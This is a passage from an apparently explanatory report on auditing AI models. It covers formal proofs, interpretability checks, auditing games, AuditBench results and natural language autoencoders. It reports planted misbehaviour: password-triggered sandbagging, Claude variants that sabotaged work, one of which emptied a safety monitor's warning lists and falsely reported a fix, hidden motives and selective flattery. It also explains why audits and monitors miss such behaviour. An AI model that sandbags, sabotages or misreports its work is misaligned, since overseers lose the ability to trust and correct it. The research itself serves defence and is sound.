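The last proof saves almost no computation on models this small, but the computation it needs grows more slowly as the vocabulary gets larger. Its result is weak because the explanation leaves out parts of the model. Gross and colleagues found that a single pattern accounted for nearly all of the model's attention scores, with a strength of about 7,440, compared with 15 for the next strongest. To use this finding with little computation, they described each of the four matrices behind the scores as a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looked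 like random noise.

A proof must cover the case where noise doesn't cancel out. A hundred errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if they all have the same sign. Ruling out this worst case would have required the large computation that the explanation was meant to avoid. Allowing for it in the attention scores alone lowered the proved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The researchers suggested accepting probabilistic bounds instead, or retraining the model to remove the noise.

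*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging interpretability research, because a good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation. Later work has extended the method to models that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and related algebra. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that people have written every proof by hand. The paper proposes starting from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but lists building the formal proof as remaining work.

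Even a tight bound of this kind is weaker than Astrée's guarantee. A proved accuracy of 98.5 percent allows errors on up to 1.5 percent of lists, and these could include every list that contains a rare hidden trigger.

### Checking that an explanation is true

An auditor who explains a model from its internals also needs to know whether the explanation matches what the model computes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2025) presents a test for this based on abstract interpretation. It treats the explanation as a second, readable program that runs in parallel with the model. One function, α, translates the model's activations into the explanation's terms, and another, γ, translates back.

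Palumbo and colleagues require the explanation to predict the model's internal state after every step. It must do so both when it starts from the model's true previous state and when it has run on its own from the beginning, since small errors can build up. They also require that the explanation can replace the model's own computation, for one step or for all steps so far, without changing the final answer. This makes four axioms. The first, for example, requires at every step i that

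Pr[α(model's state after step i) = explanation's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over randomly drawn inputs and ε is the permitted error rate.

In the Cousots' theory, the corresponding condition holds for every state. Here it only has to hold with high probability, which is estimated from test inputs, so an explanation can meet the axioms without being sound.

They tried the method on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logic puzzle with ten clauses and five variables has a solution. The first layer reads the clauses. In the second, 34 neurons each respond when certain combinations of true and false values solve the puzzle, and the model classifies the puzzle as solvable if any of them is strongly active. Their explanation of the first layer matched the model on all 80,000 test puzzles, so the explanation's error rate is below 0.004 percent, at 95 percent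 confidence.

For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared a simple explanation with a more complicated one. At 95 percent confidence, the simple explanation got the neurons' state wrong on at most 31 percent of puzzles, and the complicated one on at most 18 percent. But substituting the simple explanation into the model changed at most 0.3 percent of its answers, compared with 1.3 percent for the complicated one. An auditor who checked only the outputs would therefore have preferred the less accurate explanation of the neurons.

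Whether an explanation matches a model also depends on how closely two states must agree to count as equal. A published explanation of a model that does modular addition matched perfectly when the researchers counted states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but never matched when they instead compared one step's numbers rounded to one decimal place.

Network verifiers can replace such sampling with proof on small regions of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network to a copy of one of its circuits, feed both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close throughout a region. On image classifiers, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify statements about attention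 in transformers, such as that the same tokens receive the most attention when the input changes slightly. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to mechanisms extracted from one transformer block at a time, with the aim of combining the certificates into one for the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to the tools that auditors use. They first reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active sparse autoencoder features before and after. In one example, a request about culturing a pathogen activated features for pathogens, but a reworded version activated features for workplace culture, so an auditor relying on the features would have missed the reworded request. They scored the overlap between the two sets of features from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average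 overlap to 0.37 in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 0.78 in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

They then proved limits on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activation. In an early layer of GPT-2, the difference was typically below 1 in every coordinate, but rewording a sentence can change the activation by about as much. The difference was larger in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent, but the verifier could still guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20.

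The autoencoder may not cause all of this. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word after 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements, so a faithful tool should sometimes show different features. For the proofs, Ladner and Althoff drew a region around sampled activations at each layer, because verifiers can't yet follow a whole set of sentences through the full model. Nobody has proved that this region contains the activations for every rewording, so the proofs may miss some.

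### Models built for analysis

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. For the 2026 competition, one researcher trained image classifiers so that a verifier could prove their answers would stay the same when pixels changed slightly. With a limit of 8/255 of each pixel's range, the best classifier labelled 58 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove about 35 percent both correct and stable. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90 percent of the same pictures correctly, but without such proofs.

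Another approach is to make the network readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Deleting a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task, which is evidence that the model uses the circuit. To apply this to existing models, the researchers trained sparse models together with "bridges", which convert a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

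*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that works on one set of texts may be incomplete on another.

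A small circuit is easier to verify, but it still needs a proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a declared set. If their decisions differ on any of those inputs, the solver can return one as a counterexample. Methods that looked for suitable circuits in already trained models failed, so the researchers took a different approach, which they describe as "we build the object we can verify". They don't claim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end.

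### Proofs about the software around a model

An AI agent acts through ordinary software, which sends its emails and runs its commands. Unlike the model, this software meets several preconditions for a sound analysis. It has an exact definition, and a machine can recognise a fault such as "acted without a permission check". A proof about this software can treat the model as an unknown source of requests, so it holds regardless of the model's size or goals.

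In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) gives such a proof for his company's agent platform. The platform carries out a request only if it passes four checks. The proof checker Rocq has confirmed 454 theorems about a mathematical description of this design. The theorems cover agents that call other agents, to any depth.

McCann's main theorem guarantees only that a program makes at least one check before it acts. McCann defines a safe program using a flag that must be on before the program can act. The flag turns on at the first check, whatever the result, and never turns off. A program that made one check, ignored a refusal and then acted without any further checks would therefore count as safe. McCann's software does check each request and stop after a refusal, but its design ensures this, not the theorem. A proof checker can't detect this kind of gap, because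 the proof of the stated property is correct.

The deployed software also has to match its mathematical description. McCann compared the two on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests and ended with no disagreements. The 188th random input had exposed a real bug that earlier tests missed.

### How much should anyone try to prove?

The most ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm in a year.

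Critics reply that the first two parts don't exist for the harms people worry about most. Proving that an assistant's medical advice hurts nobody would require a world model that predicts how patients' bodies respond and which patients will misread the advice. A better verifier wouldn't make up for the lack of such a model. The Airbus proof also needed a world model, but a list of sensor ranges and a maximum flight time was enough.

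The programme is more convincing where engineers already have the equations. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned networks that plan the flow of electricity through a power grid. The physical laws of the grid and the limits of its equipment served as world model and specification. Verifiers had to determine whether any permitted change in demand could make the network's plan violate them by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples. Supporters can reasonably hope to extend this to other well-understood systems, though open-ended conversation has no comparable equations. AI agents that write verifiers may speed up the work.

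Some interpretability researchers have a more modest goal, which they call debuggability. They want to trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and prove that the change works on a precisely defined set of inputs without causing damage elsewhere in that set. They don't expect to prove that a model will never produce harmful output. They compare this to web browsers, where engineers can prove that particular routines use memory safely but not that the browser will never crash.

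The evidence so far favours this view. Every proof described here covers a defined set of inputs, which is small compared with the range of things people type into a chatbot. Auditors would find it hard to choose the right set before anyone knows what triggers the bad behaviour. For example, a proof covering every prompt that doesn't mention the user's employer would miss the flattery in the AuditBench model that flatters only Anthropic's researchers. A developer could avoid this problem by making the deployed model refuse any input outside the proved set. That might suit a model that reads a form with a few fixed fields, but it wouldn't work for a general assistant.

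## How much do automated audits find?

Evidence about how well audits work on a general assistant has to come from experiments. Since March 2025, researchers have planted unwanted behaviours in language models and counted how often auditors find them. On the largest benchmark, an agent with the best available tool succeeds in 58 percent of its runs. The success rate varies widely depending on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Few experiments have included harmless models, so there is little evidence on how often audits raise false alarms.

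### From human teams to agents

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published an auditing game, in which auditors investigate a model without knowing what its makers did to it. The target was the chocolate-adding model described earlier, which the researchers had also trained to hide its motive of exploiting biases in the reward model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the motive.

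Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because they need skilled people and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published that July, therefore tested AI agents on the same model. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that a single agent found the root cause 10 to 13 percent of the time, while a "super-agent" that combined the findings of several investigations found it 42 percent of the time. Repetition alone could produce a gain of that size, since four independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 43 percent of the time.

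Another agent from the project, which holds hundreds of conversations with a target in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This suggests that a behaviour is easier to find than the motive behind it, although the two tests used different targets.

### Audits of harmless models

None of these figures measures how often the auditors would flag a model that had nothing wrong with it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested this by including harmless models designed to look suspicious. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model seem safe. A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

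Two of the five models were sandbagging. The red team had trained them to imitate a much smaller model unless a password appeared in the prompt. Cedar did this on many kinds of test, while Oak did it only on hacking exercises. Oak's password was a list of software tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models were harmless. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

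In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. Its members could read transcripts, prompt the models however they liked and run probes for deception on the activations, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rated every harmless model more than 90 percent likely to be sandbagging, and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. They were right about Oak partly by luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test, where it was performing normally.

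The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tests. But they also responded to harmless double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Coverity's customers also didn't trust correct alarms that they couldn't understand.

For the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. This exposed Cedar and reduced the team's suspicion of Maple, but the team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, where it would probably have caught Oak. The final score was two out of five. Even with more time, an improvement after training would not have proved that a model was sandbagging, because the training sometimes improved harmless models too.

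Developers with access to training could therefore repair the models, even though no kind of access was enough to detect sandbagging reliably. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models in this way before testing them, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This training can remove a fault that nobody has found, and static analysis has no obvious equivalent.

Anthropic's own game, which Treutlein and colleagues published in January 2026, went much better. Three of its five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and the other two were harmless. When told to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem. An auditing agent called Petri, which turns short instructions into long test conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts. Given two hours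 with the results, a human researcher identified all five models correctly. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them, because the harmless variants also misbehaved in various minor ways. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The false-alarm problem arose here inside the auditing software, before any person had seen a report.

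The two games differed most in how hard the models were to catch. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide, while Taylor's red team built its models to defeat the auditors. Across both games, the auditors wrongly accused three of the five harmless models, all in Taylor's game. Five models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### AuditBench in full

AuditBench offers much more data. Each of its 14 behaviours appears in four versions of the target, which makes 56 models. The versions differ in two respects:

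- **How the model acquired the behaviour.** Half the models learned it from invented documents that describe it. The other half learned it from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **How the model learned not to confess.** Half the models trained on answers from which another model had removed any confession. For the rest, a method called KTO also penalised the original confessions, and this made the models confess less often.

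The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs of each set on each of 56 targets, or 11,648 runs in all. The agent could chat with the target in every run. As in the example audit, a run succeeded if at least one of up to ten predictions was right. The table gives the success rate over all targets for several of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
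| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without batches | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the target continue raw text outside any conversation. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling makes it begin its reply with chosen words. These are all black-box tools. In the batch versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the software runs them all at once. Steering is a white-box method that adds a fixed list of numbers to the target's activations to change its behaviour.

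Success rates differed widely between the four kinds of target. Batched text completion succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall average of 58.0 percent implies a rate of only about 31 percent on conversation-trained models. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3 percent on document-trained models without KTO to 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with it. On that hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

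White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models without KTO, and they lowered the success rate on the two KTO groups by about 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

Success also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries added, the agent found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. These differences make repeated runs less useful. Five runs would find almost 90 percent of the behaviours if every run had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success, but repeated runs with one tool will often find the same easy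 behaviours again. An auditor may therefore gain more by changing tools.

AuditBench provides no false-alarm rate, because every target had a planted behaviour. The agent was also told that there was one to find, and to continue even when it was certain it had found it. It therefore had no way to report that a model was clean. It would probably list several candidates even for a harmless model, but nobody ran that test. A safety team auditing a new model has a harder task than AuditBench's agent, because the team doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

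The researchers also adjusted the tools on 12 of the 56 targets before the main test, including the example audit's model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the sparse autoencoder helped so much. The tools may therefore have done somewhat better on those 12 targets than they would on unfamiliar models.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Before giving each tool to the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested it separately on a fixed set of prompts. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but helped the agent little. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

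Agents often fail to use a tool or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs where ordinary text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often forced the target to begin with words it would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing. The batch versions work better largely because the software chooses the prompts. On the document-trained models where batched text completion reliably found the behaviour, agents with the ordinary version succeeded only about 15 percent of the time.

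A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a method that works. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty often made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. On the easiest group of targets, the success rate fell by 5 points with Petri's summaries and by 11 with honesty steering.

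Finally, an agent may see the right evidence and misinterpret it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the listed test cases. The sparse autoencoder's output included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

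The separate tests are easier because the judge already knows what to look for, just as Coverity's engineers knew about Heartbleed when they repaired their analyser. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current agent would probably succeed more often with the same tools and targets. But current agents also have to audit stronger models than Llama 3.3.

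### Auditing from the inside

The NLA experiment of May 2026 used the same model as the first human game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Unlike agents in earlier work, they could find it without access to the training data that had given the model its hidden motive. This helps outside auditors, who may not have access to a developer's training data. But Anthropic gives a success rate of only 12 to 15 percent for such agents, so a single run that found nothing would be weak evidence that the model had no problem. This rate is not directly comparable with the 10 to 13 percent for the 2025 agents, because the tools and conditions were different.

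Auditors can also examine individual neurons. Most researchers had given up on interpreting them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about Saint John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

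*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) audits a retrained model by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, and uses the differences to find planted behaviours, including backdoors. Some of its methods find the behaviour from the weights, which could help when nobody can guess the input that triggers it. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, and a fault already present in the original would not show up as a difference.

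Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had retrained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the retraining methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Taylor and colleagues had listed this shallow "unlearning" as one way developers could cause sandbagging by accident. This fault is more realistic than a password planted by a red team, because the developers were trying to make the model safer.

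### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Static analysers seem to be much better at finding bugs that researchers insert through small code changes than bugs that programmers make. A planted behaviour is similarly a small addition to a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Minder and colleagues showing that the narrow training used to plant such behaviours changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace.

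Some AuditBench successes seem to depend on how the behaviour was planted. Text completion works best on models trained on documents, probably because a model that continues raw text tends to reproduce what it read. User sampling, in which the target writes a user's message, exposed the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only praise in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and discovered the favouritism. A behaviour that arises naturally may have no such specialised training data for these tools to reveal.

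Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. AuditBench models learned not to confess, and Taylor's sandbagging models learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag on its own might write down its plan where auditors could read it. But it might also resist the retraining that exposed Cedar, so tests on planted behaviours could either understate or overstate how well audits would find behaviours that arise on their own.

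The AuditBench results show that a single detection rate is a poor guide to other cases. Average success rates for the same 14 behaviours in the same base model ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent, depending only on how the researchers trained the behaviours into the model. Nobody knows which of these figures, if any, is closest to the rate for a behaviour that arose by accident.

Automated methods have found some faults that nobody planted. After the first AuditBench audits, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for such behaviours. In about 20 percent of the transcripts, the target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply too. Nearly all of these came from models trained with KTO. A bug had put a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in an average of 11 percent of the training examples. The researchers corrected the data, retrained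 the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with this fault fell from 66.3 percent to almost none. The scan also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce any of them.

An NLA helped find another mistake in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. People already knew about the Russian answers, so the NLA helped explain this behaviour but didn't detect it. Anthropic's conversational agent did find an unplanted behaviour in Claude 4, a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

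Such cases prove that audits can catch natural faults, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them, because nobody knows how many faults the same audits missed. Habib and Pradel could calculate one for bug checkers because they started from bugs that developers had already fixed. AI companies could build a similar collection by recording behaviours that came to light after release and keeping the affected versions of each model. Researchers could then test whether an auditing agent would have found those behaviours beforehand. This would still leave out faults that nobody has discovered, but it would avoid the artefacts introduced by planting faults deliberately.

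### How reliable can the tools become?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has stopped aiming for a full account of how networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work that helps directly with the safety of advanced AI, with experiments to measure progress. A full account would be the closest thing interpretability could offer to a sound analyser's coverage of every input. Without one, a team can still produce useful auditing tools, but it has to justify them by how often they work.

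*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift by Anthropic's team towards research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Monitors based on tools that translate activations into text already run in Anthropic's products, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata thinks much of the field misread the evidence when it concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that some of that evidence came from design flaws in an early image model. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary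 improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent were. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and Shone and Dunlap's results on language models fit it.

If Cammarata is right, auditors will get much better evidence from a model's internals. They would still have to interpret that evidence, which the AuditBench agents often failed to do. Even a readable description of every neuron would not be a proof about all inputs, because billions of individually simple parts can combine in ways nobody has checked.

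White-box tools may become more important even without such a breakthrough. Black-box tools performed best on AuditBench, but Lindsey expects them to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AuditBench's main results come from one older model, Llama 3.3, so they can't show whether black-box tools would still perform best on models like these.

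## When an audit reports something, how often is it true?

An auditing agent that relies on white-box tools may act on a false description of the model's internals. In the best-studied case, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) applied to Claude Opus 4.6, about two thirds of the NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were true, but only about a quarter of its claims about details were. Nobody has a similar figure for claims about what the model was thinking, because there is no known answer to check them against.

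### What an NLA learns to do

An NLA's two parts both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a single activation, h, and writes a short explanation, z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an activation of its own, R(z). Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert this into a score called the fraction of variance explained:

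FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean of all the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that always outputs the mean scores 0. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first teach it to imitate summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They then train it on the loss. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this loss measures only whether the text identifies the activation. A description can identify something and still be false. For example, "the man drinking champagne" may lead you to the right guest at a party even if he is drinking water.

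In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text stated that a performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, and later as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but they would still convey to a reconstructor that the text was giving somebody's real name.

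### Claims about the text

Some of an NLA's claims are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations and judge each one. Haiku did both fairly reliably.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | about 64% |
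| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | about 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | about 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one false claim in the NLA's output was that a passage about Korean historical records cited a particular chronicle.

NLAs for smaller models do worse. Lek and colleagues checked four that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of their claims. The explanations were still very informative, since a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. On Anthropic's own models, confabulation stayed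 roughly flat.

### Starting from false explanations

In 2026, other researchers tested how much the result depends on the initial summaries. They trained one NLA normally and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the first's 0.70, but about 99 percent of its claims were still implausible at the end. Even the normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training on the loss.

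A few true words may have been enough for the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything false, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last word matters most for reconstruction. Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps.

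The study used one small and fairly old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard recipe. Its percentages probably don't carry over to large models, since the Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims despite a lower reconstruction score (an FVE of 0.61). That comparison also supports the study's main conclusion that a good reconstruction score is not evidence that the explanations are true.

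To improve factual accuracy, a later experiment on another model, Qwen 3.6-27B, added a reward for the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in the explanation that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 training steps this share rose from 12 to 42 percent, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. The method only checks for matching words, and so far it has been tried on one model. It also can't reward true claims about the model's reasoning, because those can't be checked against the source text. It could even make these claims harder to judge, because readers would see fewer of the obvious errors about the text that now give them reason to distrust the rest of an explanation.

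Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the explanation correctly narrows this to left or right. The reconstructor's best single guess is still zero, because left and right average to zero just as all four directions do, so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Knowing that the answer is left or right helps with this task, so the verbaliser is rewarded for saying so. On three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84 percent to 61–73 percent, which is still a majority.

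### Checks that help

Anthropic's researchers trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens. They compared the claims at the last token of each text with those at the preceding tokens, and found that true claims recurred more often than false ones. But nearby activations have much in common, so their explanations are not independent evidence, and a systematic mistake could recur too.

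Another check is to delete a claim from the explanation and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The check could also mislead, because the reconstructor can rely on false details. In the experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, before the change to the reward, about 90 percent of the specific names, numbers and quotations were false, yet replacing them with others damaged the reconstruction three times as much as rewriting the general themes.

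The best way to check a finding is with an independent method. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and they also referred to deception. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, to confirm that the model had computed an answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's. The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An agent that searched the explanations for "deception" might have raised a false alarm.

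Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. NLA explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the explanation captured something the model uses, but it doesn't confirm every statement in the explanation.

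### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Some models write that they suspect a test, but others might suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this unstated awareness in Opus 4.6. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the 50 explanations.

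They couldn't observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it:

- **Tests or ordinary use.** They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use.
- **Steering.** They steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests.

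The measure generally moved in the expected direction. Steering had the predicted effect on all six evaluations in the main test, and none of the 11 rewritten evaluations scored higher than the original, though several differences were within the noise. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

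The study also gives a rare estimate of how often an NLA raises false alarms. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 percent as an approximate noise floor, the rate to expect when the model has no reason to suspect a test. The flag rate exceeded 5 percent in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

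With only 50 transcripts, the 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 2 runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a score just above 5 percent is hard to distinguish from the floor, while 26 percent is clearly higher. The floor also rises with the number of explanations the auditor reads. If false flags occur at random, reading 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would raise a floor of 4 percent to about 34 percent.

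Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time. They recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than the model openly stated it.

Some of these results may reflect the verbaliser's own inferences rather than the target model's. The verbaliser began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise a benchmark from the content of an activation even if the target model did not. The researchers acknowledge that a verbaliser could make inferences of this kind. The rewriting experiment can't show which model recognised the benchmark, because more realistic prompts would make it harder for either to do so. Steering is better evidence, but the researchers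 derived the steering numbers from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. It therefore shows that an NLA can report the idea of being tested when somebody has inserted it, which is easier than detecting the idea when it arises naturally.

### A test model with a built-in answer

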